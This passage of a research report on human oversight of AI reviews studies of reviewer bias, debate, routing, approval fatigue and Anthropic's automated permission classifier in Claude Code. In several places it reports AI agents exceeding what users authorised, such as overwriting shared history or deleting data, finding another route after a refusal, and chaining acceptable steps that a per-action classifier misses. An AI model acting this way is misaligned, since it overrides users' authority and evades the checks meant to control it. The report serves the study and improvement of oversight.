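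### Time, attachment and lost advice

Judging first takes time, because the reviewer has to do the whole task before getting any help. A hospital that bought an AI to reduce its reading workload would lose much of the time saved. The problem is greatest for open-ended work. A developer who had to write a program before reviewing the AI's version would have no use for the AI, but could still write down what a few inputs should produce before opening the code. A participant in *Looks Fine to Me* who had noted that a charge and an equal refund should total zero would have had the test that exposed the defect. Writing down expected results takes much less time than producing a full answer, though it protects only against the faults the developer thinks of.

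People can also start to defend a verdict once they have recorded it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which 27 people had answered a visual puzzle and the AI then gave a different answer. For each extra point of confidence in their first answer, on a five-point scale, the odds that they adopted the AI's answer fell by 42%. At that rate, someone with a 50% chance of switching would have a 37% chance if they were one point more confident and a 25% chance if they were two points more confident. The residents also switched less often when they were more confident, changing the category in 27% of readings where their first confidence was 2 out of 5 and in 3.6% where it was 5.

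Sticking with an answer can be reasonable rather than stubborn, because people can't see whether their answer is right, and confidence is a reasonable guide if they tend to be right when they feel sure. The puzzle analysis was exploratory and did not compare people who recorded an answer with people who did not, so it can't show that writing an answer down made people more attached to it.

The fourth step of the procedure may make matters worse, because keeping the first verdict is less work if the reviewer has to explain changing it but not keeping it. An organisation could remove this imbalance by asking for a reason whenever the reviewer's first verdict differs from the AI's answer, whichever one the reviewer chooses.

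*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who checked legal requirements with and without an AI's recommendations. People working without the recommendations did worse than the AI on every requirement. When people had the recommendations, they accepted some wrong ones but caught most, and they gained more from the correct ones than they lost from the wrong ones. In work like this, where the AI is the better judge, a reviewer who holds on to a weak first answer may do more harm than one who defers too readily.

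Forensic scientists have a similar dispute about whether context makes experts more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a model by William Thompson in which irrelevant information leads examiners to declare a match on weaker evidence, which can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. Stewart and Kukucka add that a court may count the same fact twice, once directly and once through the examiner it influenced. AI review carries the same risk, because a manager who sees the AI and the reviewer agree may mistake this for two separate opinions when the reviewer has only repeated the AI's.

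### When an alert has already spoken

Some reviewers can't start with an open mind because an alert prompted the review. A security analyst who opens an event from the alert queue already knows that a detector flagged it as suspicious.

Forensic laboratories face this problem whenever the police send them evidence against a suspect. In one solution that CSAFE's *How Much Information is Too Much* (2019) describes, a case manager who knows the full context gives the examiner only what the analysis requires. Software could do the same for the analyst by showing the raw event and hiding the severity score and suspected attack type until the analyst has recorded a judgment.

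The analyst would still know that an alert had fired. Laboratories can hide similar information with evidence line-ups, in which the examiner compares the crime-scene sample with several others, including some known to be unrelated to the crime. A security team could likewise mix unflagged events into the queue. If it added one for every alert, the 37 alerts from the strict setting in the earlier example would lead to 74 reviews, which would take almost four hours instead of two.

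Hiding the alert would also discard useful evidence. In that example, one output in 1,000 was faulty overall, compared with about one in five of those with an alert. A reviewer who didn't know which outputs had triggered an alert would have no reason to examine them more closely. If the item is short enough to read in full, a better compromise is to tell the reviewer that there was an alert but withhold its location and cause until they have checked the item themselves. This is hardly practical for a log of 10,000 lines, where the reviewer will have to start with the lines the detector flagged.

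## Showing the reviewer alternatives and counter-arguments

Most reviewers who judge a case first still see the AI's answer later, and many then give up their own correct verdict. Other safeguards show reviewers a reason to think the AI's answer might be wrong, along with the answer and the reasons for it.

Psychologists call this "considering the opposite". Recchia and colleagues cite 1984 work by Lord and others, who found that people show less confirmation bias when they explicitly consider other possibilities. The method targets the mistake people made in the bead experiments, where they ignored how well the evidence fitted the alternative. For example, a bright spot on a head scan fits a bleed, but it may also fit a harmless calcium deposit. A radiologist thinking only of a bleed may count the spot as proof, while one considering both explanations has to ask which makes the spot more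 likely.

The AI can argue for each possible answer, list several candidates, or present evidence for and against every option without recommending one. Two copies of a model can also debate each other in front of the reviewer. A more loosely related method splits the task into parts so that the reviewer judges each step, not only the conclusion.

### Arguments for both answers

Before their study of online research, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people each answer four two-choice questions on similar topics. Participants answered each question, discussed it with the language model GPT-3.5 in an open-ended chat, and then answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on three of each person's four. Before the chat, a randomly chosen half of the participants also read an argument by the model for each of the two answers.

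Participants were right 55% of the time before the chat and 71% after it, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's answers. Those who read both arguments finished at 73% and the others at 69%, but the arguments had no significant effect on accuracy.

The arguments did make people more cautious. On average, participants raised the odds they gave to the model's answer about threefold if they had read both arguments, and about fivefold if they had not. In an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance, those who had read the arguments were also right significantly more often on the questions that the model got wrong, with no matching loss on the other questions. However, their probability estimates were less accurate overall, probably because they doubted a model that was usually right.

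Each participant had only one question that the model got wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants answered it correctly. In 20 of those cases, the model supported the right answer during the chat, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers asked it directly. In 12 more, the participant had apparently chosen the right answer by mistake, already knew it, asked someone else, or learned nothing useful from the model. In the remaining 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from several of its replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model whose mistakes are consistent.

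### Three candidate answers

A much larger study had less encouraging results. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items. The items came from eight datasets, many of which involved tasks similar to overseeing an AI. For example, raters decided whether a chatbot's last message was deceptive, or whether a household robot should refuse a task.

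Some raters worked alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers from the model Claude Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale but without the model's confidence. Another group worked through each task in parts with help from the model Gemini. For every item, the researchers took the most common answer among three raters and checked whether the model alone had been right.

| | Alone | With Sonnet's candidates | Alone | In parts with Gemini |
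|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Items the model got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Items the model got right | 76% | 84% | 78% | 89% |

The first two columns split the items by Sonnet's answers and the last two by Gemini's. The bottom row follows from the other figures that Shi and colleagues report.

Sonnet got about 1,370 items wrong. Raters working alone corrected roughly 500 of them, compared with 280 for raters who saw the candidates. Overall accuracy was nearly the same in both groups because the raters who saw the candidates did better on the items Sonnet got right.

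Raters rarely chose a correct alternative even when it was on the screen. When Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong and another was right, only 11% of raters who picked from the list in the deception task chose the right one. In a task where raters judged which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred, 16% did. Both tasks have two possible answers, so random guessing would have been right about half the time. Some of these items may mislead people as well as models, but raters working alone still corrected 37% of Sonnet's errors across all tasks.

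The raters could not see which candidate Sonnet preferred, but its rationales may still have influenced them. In one item, a user had asked whether studies had found bad effects of music on hormones. The two replies made the same four points, but one ended by asking whether these resembled what the user had seen in a film. The user had preferred that reply, and all three raters working alone chose it too. Sonnet wrote in its rationale that the question was out of place, and all three raters who saw the candidates chose the other reply. The earlier conversation may have mentioned the film, but the raters couldn't see it, so their choice isn't clearly a mistake.

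### Splitting the task into parts

In the other form of assistance, Gemini divided the task into smaller questions and answered each one several times. It filled in answers where its attempts mostly agreed, and the rater could edit these and answer the rest. Gemini then either split the unresolved questions further or combined the answers into a final response for the rater to review. The aim was to focus human effort on the questions that Gemini answered inconsistently.

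In practice, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts in a dataset of questions about different cultures, and 86.5% of sessions had no blanks. Most raters were therefore still reviewing the AI's answers, only in smaller pieces. On the item about music and hormones, all three raters agreed with what Gemini had already filled in: that the user's message did not mention a film, that the question about the film was irrelevant, and that the other reply was better.

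Splitting a task can work when the answers to the parts add up to an answer to the whole. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested an earlier version on questions the model was unsure about. It found gains of 10 points on factual questions and 25 on questions about long texts, but none in detecting deception. The paper suggests that the parts covered what a conversation was about rather than whether the AI was being deceptive, in which case a reviewer could answer every part correctly and still miss the deception.

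### Why the two experiments may differ

Shi and colleagues' comparison of the three conditions is observational. They collected data for the conditions in separate online studies, and their records don't show that they assigned raters at random, so the groups may have differed in skill or effort. For example, raters working alone correctly rejected 89.7% of the detailed robot plans that were unsafe, compared with 81.2% for raters with candidates and 84.9% for those working in parts. But only 11 people worked alone on the robot tasks, so a few careful raters could explain much of that gap.

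Differences in skill are a less likely explanation for the main pattern. Less able raters should also have done worse on the items the model got right, but the assisted raters did better on those.

Poor advice may explain part of the damage. On one set of factual questions, accuracy fell by 26.3 points when raters saw the candidates. The assistant that wrote the candidates had no web search, although the version of Sonnet tested by itself did. Raters working alone may have looked up answers, but the researchers don't know how many did.

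The experiments also used different comparison groups. Everyone in Recchia and colleagues' experiment talked to the AI, so people who read both arguments were compared with people who consulted an AI without them. Shi and colleagues compared assisted raters with people who had no AI. Showing reviewers alternatives could therefore be better than showing them one answer but worse than giving them no AI help.

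Participants also differed in how many well-founded answers they could abandon. Recchia and colleagues' participants began only slightly better than chance, so they had few. Raters in the larger study had more, because they were nearly as accurate as Sonnet when working alone and often had knowledge that it lacked.

The experiments also showed people different material. Recchia and colleagues had the model argue for both answers, so participants always saw an argument for the correct one. A list of candidates can omit the correct answer or include it with a weak rationale. Participants in the smaller experiment also spent a median of seven minutes on each of four questions, whereas the 416 raters made an average of about 86 judgements each. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign people to judge the same items with no AI help, one AI answer, ranked candidates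 or equally strong arguments for each answer.

### Choosing between the human and the AI

An organisation could also keep human and AI judgements separate and choose between them for each item, which researchers call routing. On 12.7% of all items, raters working alone were right and Sonnet was wrong. Perfect routing would therefore have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%.

Shi and colleagues tried several rules for choosing between the human's answer and the AI's without knowing the right answer. One rule took the answer given with more confidence, and another took the human's answer when the AI's confidence fell below a threshold. A third used both confidence scores to estimate how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing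 the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the human or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate.

These rules failed because confidence was a weak guide to who was right. For a randomly chosen pair of Sonnet's answers, one right and one wrong, its stated confidence was higher for the right one about 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Agreement among the human raters was a weaker guide, at 64%. On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all its attempts on 39 items that the raters got right, so the rule based on agreement kept Sonnet's answer each time. Routing by confidence is least useful for confident errors like these, where a reviewer is most needed.

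Routing worked better in a fact-checking experiment, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025). An AI checker correctly classified 87.7% of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human raters. Giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences, which somewhat inflates the result, but a range of other thresholds also improved accuracy.

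### Evidence without a recommendation

Jain and colleagues then tested ten ways of helping people with the sentences the AI was unsure about. Raters relied on the AI too much when they saw its explanation, confidence and verdict. When they saw only its search results and selected quotations, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. Routing with this kind of help reached 91.3% accuracy overall.

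This fits the argument that an explanation helps when it makes an answer easy to verify. But as raters improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping, and displays that pushed them towards the AI's verdict became harmful.

The computer scientist Tim Miller had proposed a broader version of this idea, called evaluative AI, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). An evaluative system may rule out unlikely options, but it doesn't have to make a recommendation. The person chooses a hypothesis to examine, and the system provides evidence for and against it. A doctor considering two diagnoses could ask what supports and contradicts each.

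Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested this with 302 people, who judged whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. Each feature of a house was given a weight of evidence for a price category, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio from the earlier odds example. A positive weight supports the category and a negative one counts against it. If the features are independent within each category, their weights can be added to get the category's total.

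One group saw the model's recommendation with the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence without the recommendation. A third saw the evidence for and against all three categories, also without a recommendation. We can compare how well people told the model's right answers from its wrong ones by counting disagreement with a wrong answer as a hit and disagreement with a right answer as a false alarm.

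| What people saw | Disagreed when the model was wrong | Disagreed when the model was right | Approximate d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its evidence | 26% | 18% | 0.3 |
| Evidence for a hidden recommendation | 46% | 41% | 0.1 |
| Evidence for and against every category | 47% | 24% | 0.6 |

Merely hiding the recommendation made people disagree with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. Showing evidence about every category also made them more selective about when to disagree. Their sensitivity was still low, however, and people who disagree with a wrong answer may choose another wrong one. They had no defence against misleading evidence. For one house, participants chose the medium price that the evidence favoured, but the true price was high.

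A second test was less successful. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) had 375 people estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. Kornowicz measured error with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the estimated probability and the outcome. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

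| What people saw | Brier score | Seconds per person judged |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only, shown at once | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in accuracy could have been due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that evaluative AI made people worse. Asking for evidence took longer than seeing a recommendation, with no measurable gain. Only 63% of the people who could request evidence opened both sides every time. When participants later described how they had decided, those who had help from the AI mentioned fewer of the individuals' characteristics than those who had worked alone.

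The models' error rates and the number of possible answers may explain part of the difference between the two tests. Le and colleagues' model was wrong on half of the houses, far more often than most people would tolerate in a real system, so relying on it less was a good strategy. Kornowicz's model would have been right on 15 of the 20 individuals in the pool. Kornowicz's task also had only two possible answers, so evidence against one was evidence for the other, while the three price categories in Le and colleagues' task gave people more to compare.

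In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose having several models examine the hypotheses and evidence together. Theirs is a position paper, and the approach still needs testing.

### Debate before a human judge

In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. Each system looks for faults in the other's case, so the reviewer doesn't have to find every weakness alone, as they would with a list of candidates.

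Two recent experiments compared debate to advice from a single AI that argued for an assigned answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream beliefs about the disease and half were sceptical. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people across five conditions on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the participants began with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed.

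| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues: debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues: single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues: debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues: single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The COVID-19 experiment shows that debate can protect a correct belief. Judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when a single adviser argued for the wrong one. Among judges with mainstream beliefs, a correct judgement turned into a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser, compared with 8.6% of debates. Sceptical judges also improved after debates, but their advantage over sceptical judges with a single adviser could have been due to chance.

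Carro and colleagues found a larger improvement, but their judges in the debate condition started below the 50% expected from guessing and finished less than eight points above it. Some of those judges might have improved just by reconsidering. On a related subject that the debate had not covered, 58.4% of judges answered correctly, which was not significantly better than guessing.

A single adviser is also a weak baseline for debate. It argues for the wrong answer about half the time, so a reviewer who always follows it will be right about 50% of the time. Recchia and colleagues used a stronger baseline, a model that was right 75% of the time, and their participants did not beat it even after reading arguments for both sides. Reviewers who reach 70% accuracy with debate would still be less accurate than an AI that is right 90% of the time, although debate might help them catch some of that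 AI's mistakes.

Carro and colleagues describe earlier results as mixed. Short debates did not help people answer difficult questions about a text, but longer debates worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could consult a text the judge could not see. Rahman and colleagues' debaters also had reference sources to cite. Debate may therefore help most when it gives the reviewer new evidence, rather than two confident interpretations of the evidence they already have.

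Combining judges' votes helped too. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, group votes were right 62.5% of the time after a debate, or 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted for more. Letting judges discuss the debate before giving a final answer didn't help. Confident judgements were more often correct. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of all judgements after the debate were correct, compared with 75% of those made with confidence of at least 85 out of 100. An organisation could accept these confident judgements and send the rest to another reviewer, but in this experiment 72% of all judgements would have needed that second review.

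## Reducing and pacing the work of review

Reaching a first verdict unaided, considering counter-arguments and getting second opinions all add to the reviewer's work, so an organisation that wants careful judgement on serious items has to save effort elsewhere. It can remove unnecessary requests, merge related ones, and rank the rest by how serious their consequences are. It can then send them to someone with the capacity to judge them, and end that person's session before their attention fails.

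### Removing needless requests

Designers can decide in advance that some actions need no approval. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform on which AI agents help scientists run computing workflows. The agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project directories without asking. They must ask before submitting a workflow or writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, where a change could alter the agent's own permissions. Software can apply this rule without judging what the agent is trying to do. But an agent could still ruin the only copy of a dataset stored in a project directory.

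When designers leave too many approval requests in place, users turn them all off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Reports of problems can't show how often people who turn requests off have problems.

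In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people make better decisions when they receive fewer requests. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the task. One group reviewed every action. For another group, a language model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. A third group set their own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

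| | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Automated check first | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Own standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The automated check raised the share of requests that deserved refusal from 39% to 70%, yet people blocked no more of them, and the small difference between the two groups could easily be chance. The shorter queue did not in itself make people more careful. The experiment can't measure how much a shorter queue helps over a working day, because two minutes of decisions would hardly tire anyone.

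Standing rules worked worst because people seldom used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve each action. Only 15 unrequested actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The experiment can't show why people with rules approved more. Yan also assigned later recruits only to the rules group, which weakens the comparison.

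### Merging requests that belong together

The best evidence for merging duplicates comes from medicine. In the records that Ancker and colleagues analysed, about 26% of a typical clinician's care reminders and 32% of their drug warnings repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. Clinicians with an above-average share of repeated reminders accepted 17% of all their reminders, while the others accepted 25%. The researchers suggest cutting repeats but did not test this. Low acceptance may also cause repeats, because a reminder that a clinician ignores can appear again.

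Holding an alert until all the related results are ready can replace several interruptions with one. A participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* wanted a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back, because doctors spend so much of the day keeping track of them. The same participant dismissed alerts that appeared when a patient's chart was opened, because they had opened the chart for another reason.

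For AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues propose batch review, in which the agent finishes a unit of work and then shows all the changes together. This lets the reviewer see how one change affects another, but it suits only reversible work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes tools that instead have the reviewer approve a whole plan before the agent starts. This protects the reviewer only while the agent follows the plan.

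An "always allow" button goes further by approving every later request of the same kind along with the present one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* warns that such choices reduce fatigue but silently widen what the user trusts. Two deletion commands may look alike even though one clears a temporary folder and the other clears a folder that a whole team uses. Nobody appears to have measured how many faults reviewers catch when an agent groups its requests, so the case for grouping rests on evidence from hospital alerts and on reasoning.

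### Ranking by consequence

A ranking system determines which requests a person reviews and in what order. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes one that sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Software blocks the most dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. The software blocks safe actions if the categories are too coarse, but very fine categories take a lot of work to keep up to date.

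Hospitals have tried grading medication alerts by severity and using software that suppresses alerts based on each prescriber's past responses. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that both proved feasible in single-site studies, which is a modest result. Learning from past responses is also risky. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may approve the same request repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A filter trained on those approvals would hide the requests that a tired reviewer had stopped reading.

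People may also disagree about what is dangerous. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, collected 125 actions by coding agents, many deliberately ambiguous, and had a language model judge them as three different reviewers. The "pragmatic" reviewer considered 87 actions safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. These opinions were simulated, but real teams also have to decide whose risk tolerance the ranking should follow.

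Turan then simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. After that, the reviewer's chance of catching one falls by two percentage points per request until it reaches 20%. When the system sent this reviewer only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57% when it sent everything. No people took part, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumption that every request tires the reviewer. Still, the simulation shows how reviewing a harmless request, even correctly, can make the reviewer more likely to miss a dangerous action later.

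### The automated check in Claude Code

The largest known case of a filter replacing requests for human review is in Claude Code. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, unless the user had already chosen another setting. In October, it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

Anthropic explains that the check sorts actions in stages. Actions that only read information and commands that the user has specifically allowed go ahead. So do edits to files inside the project, because the user can inspect them later in the version control history. The system ignores permission rules so broad that they would let the agent run almost anything.

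A second language model, the classifier, judges the remaining actions. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve something. A quick first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass reasons about the actions that the first one flagged. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand.

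In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the first pass wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two passes together blocked 0.4%. Anthropic also tested the full check on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. It missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude any that nobody noticed.

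In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a set of proposed code changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Human reviewers can make the same mistake, but the user who wrote the request at least knows what they meant.

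### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the check with manual approval in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A language model rated each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severe harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained severe harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. The rate was lower with the automated check at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

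This evidence is more realistic than the 1,053-tester experiment because the users had their own work at stake. But users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, and people who work on live databases may be more likely to keep manual approval. They would then have more severe accidents even if both methods worked equally well. On the other hand, users of the automated check may have let their agents work for longer, which would create more chances for harm.

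The rate of severe harm among flagged sessions also depends on how many sessions the safety system flags. Suppose 63 sessions in each mode contained severe harm, and the system flagged all of them. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, the rate would be 6.3%. If it flagged 2,625 automated sessions, perhaps because it also flagged attempts that the check had blocked, the rate would be 2.4%. The difference in flagging would then account for the whole gap. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to report harm as a share of all sessions.

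"Manual approval" also included commands that no person saw, because many users had written rules that let commands run without a request. The automated check ignores the broadest of these rules, so some of its advantage may come from checking commands that users had let through, rather than from judging better than a person who reads the request. That would still benefit those users. Anthropic sells the product and wrote the comparison, but it also advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

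### Routing work to a reviewer with capacity

The confidence-based rules tested on human and AI answers did not account for whether the reviewer was tired or busy. Conklin and colleagues propose estimating this from the submarine's situation when a technician on board is monitoring a cybersecurity display. Their system would treat the crew's workload as high when, for example, the submarine is at periscope depth, is tracking more than 15 other vessels, or has manoeuvred at least three times in an hour. The technician would not need to wear sensors, because the submarine already records this information.

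As workload rises, the system would handle more low-value alerts itself and, for others, show the technician only the riskiest step of the AI's reasoning. With more time, the technician would check the full reasoning. The system could also send difficult cases to specialists on shore when communications allow. It would estimate exposure to attack separately and send more alerts to a person whenever the submarine's external connections are active.

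The two estimates can conflict. A submarine at periscope depth may have a busy crew and open communications at once, and Conklin and colleagues argue that an intrusion does the most damage when the crew is busiest. They therefore say that a high workload should suppress only low-value alerts, which the system must already be able to identify. They also require the system to keep every hidden alert for later audit and to send the technician occasional cases for compulsory review, so that seeing few alerts doesn't make the technician complacent.

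Nobody has tested this system on a crew. Conklin and colleagues cite laboratory work that estimated mental load with more than 90% accuracy from body-worn sensors and eye tracking, and studies that estimated drivers' load from road conditions. Their central claim is that a submarine's own data can predict when people review badly. They describe this as a hypothesis, and the thresholds still need calibration. One reason for caution is that Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept alerts. But a yearly count of visits is weak evidence of whether a clinician was overloaded at a given moment.

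Other researchers estimate capacity from the reviewer's own record. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, trained software to decide whether a person or an AI should classify each image, based partly on how the person's accuracy changed over a session. They tested it by replaying the answers of three people who had each labelled 200 simple photographs. Accuracy was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points higher than with software that ignored time, though the smallest gain could be chance. The accuracy patterns used in training came from those same people's answers, which probably inflated the results.

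In the simulations, most of the gain came from learning when each person's accuracy tended to fall. Withholding all feedback about their recent answers made results at most 0.36 points worse. A fixed schedule might therefore provide much of the benefit for someone whose accuracy follows a regular pattern. Feedback mattered more when the simulated person deviated from their usual pattern, but the software can detect whether a person has recovered only if it keeps sending them cases.

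*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) also reports gains, but only with simulated people. In one of its tasks, the accuracy of a person who handled all 200 images would fall from a peak of at least 80% to about 50% or less. That decline is far steeper than the one in the 12-minute cybersecurity task, which leaves routing more room to improve accuracy.

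Both systems let the AI decide when the person is tired. That makes sense for classifying photographs, but a reviewer is there to catch the AI's mistakes, and handing their cases back to the AI removes the check. For AI review, the software would have to send the case to another person or hold it until a reviewer had rested. Waiting does little harm if the case is a draft report, but may be impossible if it is an attack in progress.

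### Breaks, rotation and shorter sessions

The clearest measured effect of a break still comes from Mackworth's experiment, in which participants recovered fully after 30 minutes away from the clock. Mou and colleagues cite a study of radiology trainees, whose work is closer to AI review. The trainees' performance declined over each working day, partly recovered after midday breaks, and recovered less towards the end of the week. Nobody assigned the breaks at random, so food, a change in the cases or the time of day may partly explain the midday recovery.

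They also cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of the cases without cancer in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning, so they raised more false alarms later in the morning. People watching Mackworth's clock, by contrast, raised fewer alarms of any kind as time passed. An organisation that counts only missed faults could overlook a rise in false alarms.

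Mitchell and colleagues recommend mandatory breaks for people who oversee AI agents, shifts that divide long tasks between several people, and rotation between different tasks or between working with and without AI. They give no figures for how much any of these improves detection. Good evidence from other monitoring work supports breaks and session limits, but their effect on AI review is untested. Session limits also can't fix review that is poor from the start, as it was in the experiment with 1,053 testers.

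Rotation has even less direct evidence behind it. Alternating between tasks should relieve boredom, but doing two at once can worsen performance, as it did when Mackworth's participants also had to listen for a telephone. After each handover, the new reviewer also needs time to work out what is going on, which is why Bainbridge's plant operators came in early. A reviewer who needed 15 minutes to understand an agent's work before a 30-minute stint would spend a third of their time catching up. Rotation therefore suits separate items, such as scans, better than one long task by an agent.

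### The dispute over automating first review

Supporters of automated first review argue that attention is scarce and people waste most of it. Anthropic's users approved the great majority of requests, and the company argues that people who make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day are more likely to miss something important. Mitchell and colleagues, however, fear that automation pushes people out of the process, and that they then lose the skills and awareness they need when the system fails.

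Whether a filter makes the remaining faults rarer depends on which items it leaves for the reviewer. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, and a check blocks 83% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of harmless ones, the rates in Anthropic's tests.

| What the reviewer sees | Actions to review | Dangerous actions among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 10 (1 in 1,000) |
| Only what the check flags | 48 | 8.3 (about 1 in 6) |
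| Only what the check lets through | 9,952 | 1.7 (about 1 in 5,900) |

A reviewer who sees only the flagged actions has a short queue in which dangerous actions are common, so the prevalence effect should affect them less. But they can never catch the 1.7 dangerous actions that the check missed. A reviewer who sees only the actions that the check lets through could catch those, but would probably miss a lot, because they have almost as much to read as before and very little to find.

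If reviewers caught 90% of the dangerous actions in the short queue, they would stop about 7.5 of the 10. A person reading all 10,000 actions would have to catch more than three-quarters of the dangerous ones to do better. A careful expert on a small project might manage that, but the 1,053 testers would not have come close. In Claude Code, the user doesn't normally review even the flagged actions, because the agent tries another approach first, so the result depends even more on the check.

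The user then relies on a filter whose mistakes they rarely see, rather than on their own reading. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* had watched agents exceed the task without breaking any permission rule, and agents are built to look for another way when someone refuses a request. A filter that judges each action separately may therefore allow a series of acceptable steps that lead to something the user never wanted. Recording what the filter allowed and having someone examine a sample would at least make it possible to find such failures.

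The loss of practice is harder to assess, because clicking "approve" on routine commands may teach people very little. As Bainbridge argued, monitoring doesn't keep skills fresh. Removing the clicks may reduce users' awareness of what the agent is doing more than it reduces their skill. Mitchell and colleagues propose that people regularly do the underlying work without AI, which addresses skill more directly than keeping the approval requests would. Researchers could measure the loss by comparing how well people judge a dangerous request after months with an automated check and after months without one.

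The two sides agree more than they appear to. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgement, and Anthropic still wants people to review high-stakes changes. They differ over the many cases in between, where someone has to decide whether a user's vague instruction covers what the agent is about to do. Most of the misses Anthropic examined were mistakes in making this decision.

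## Testing the review process and giving reviewers the means to object

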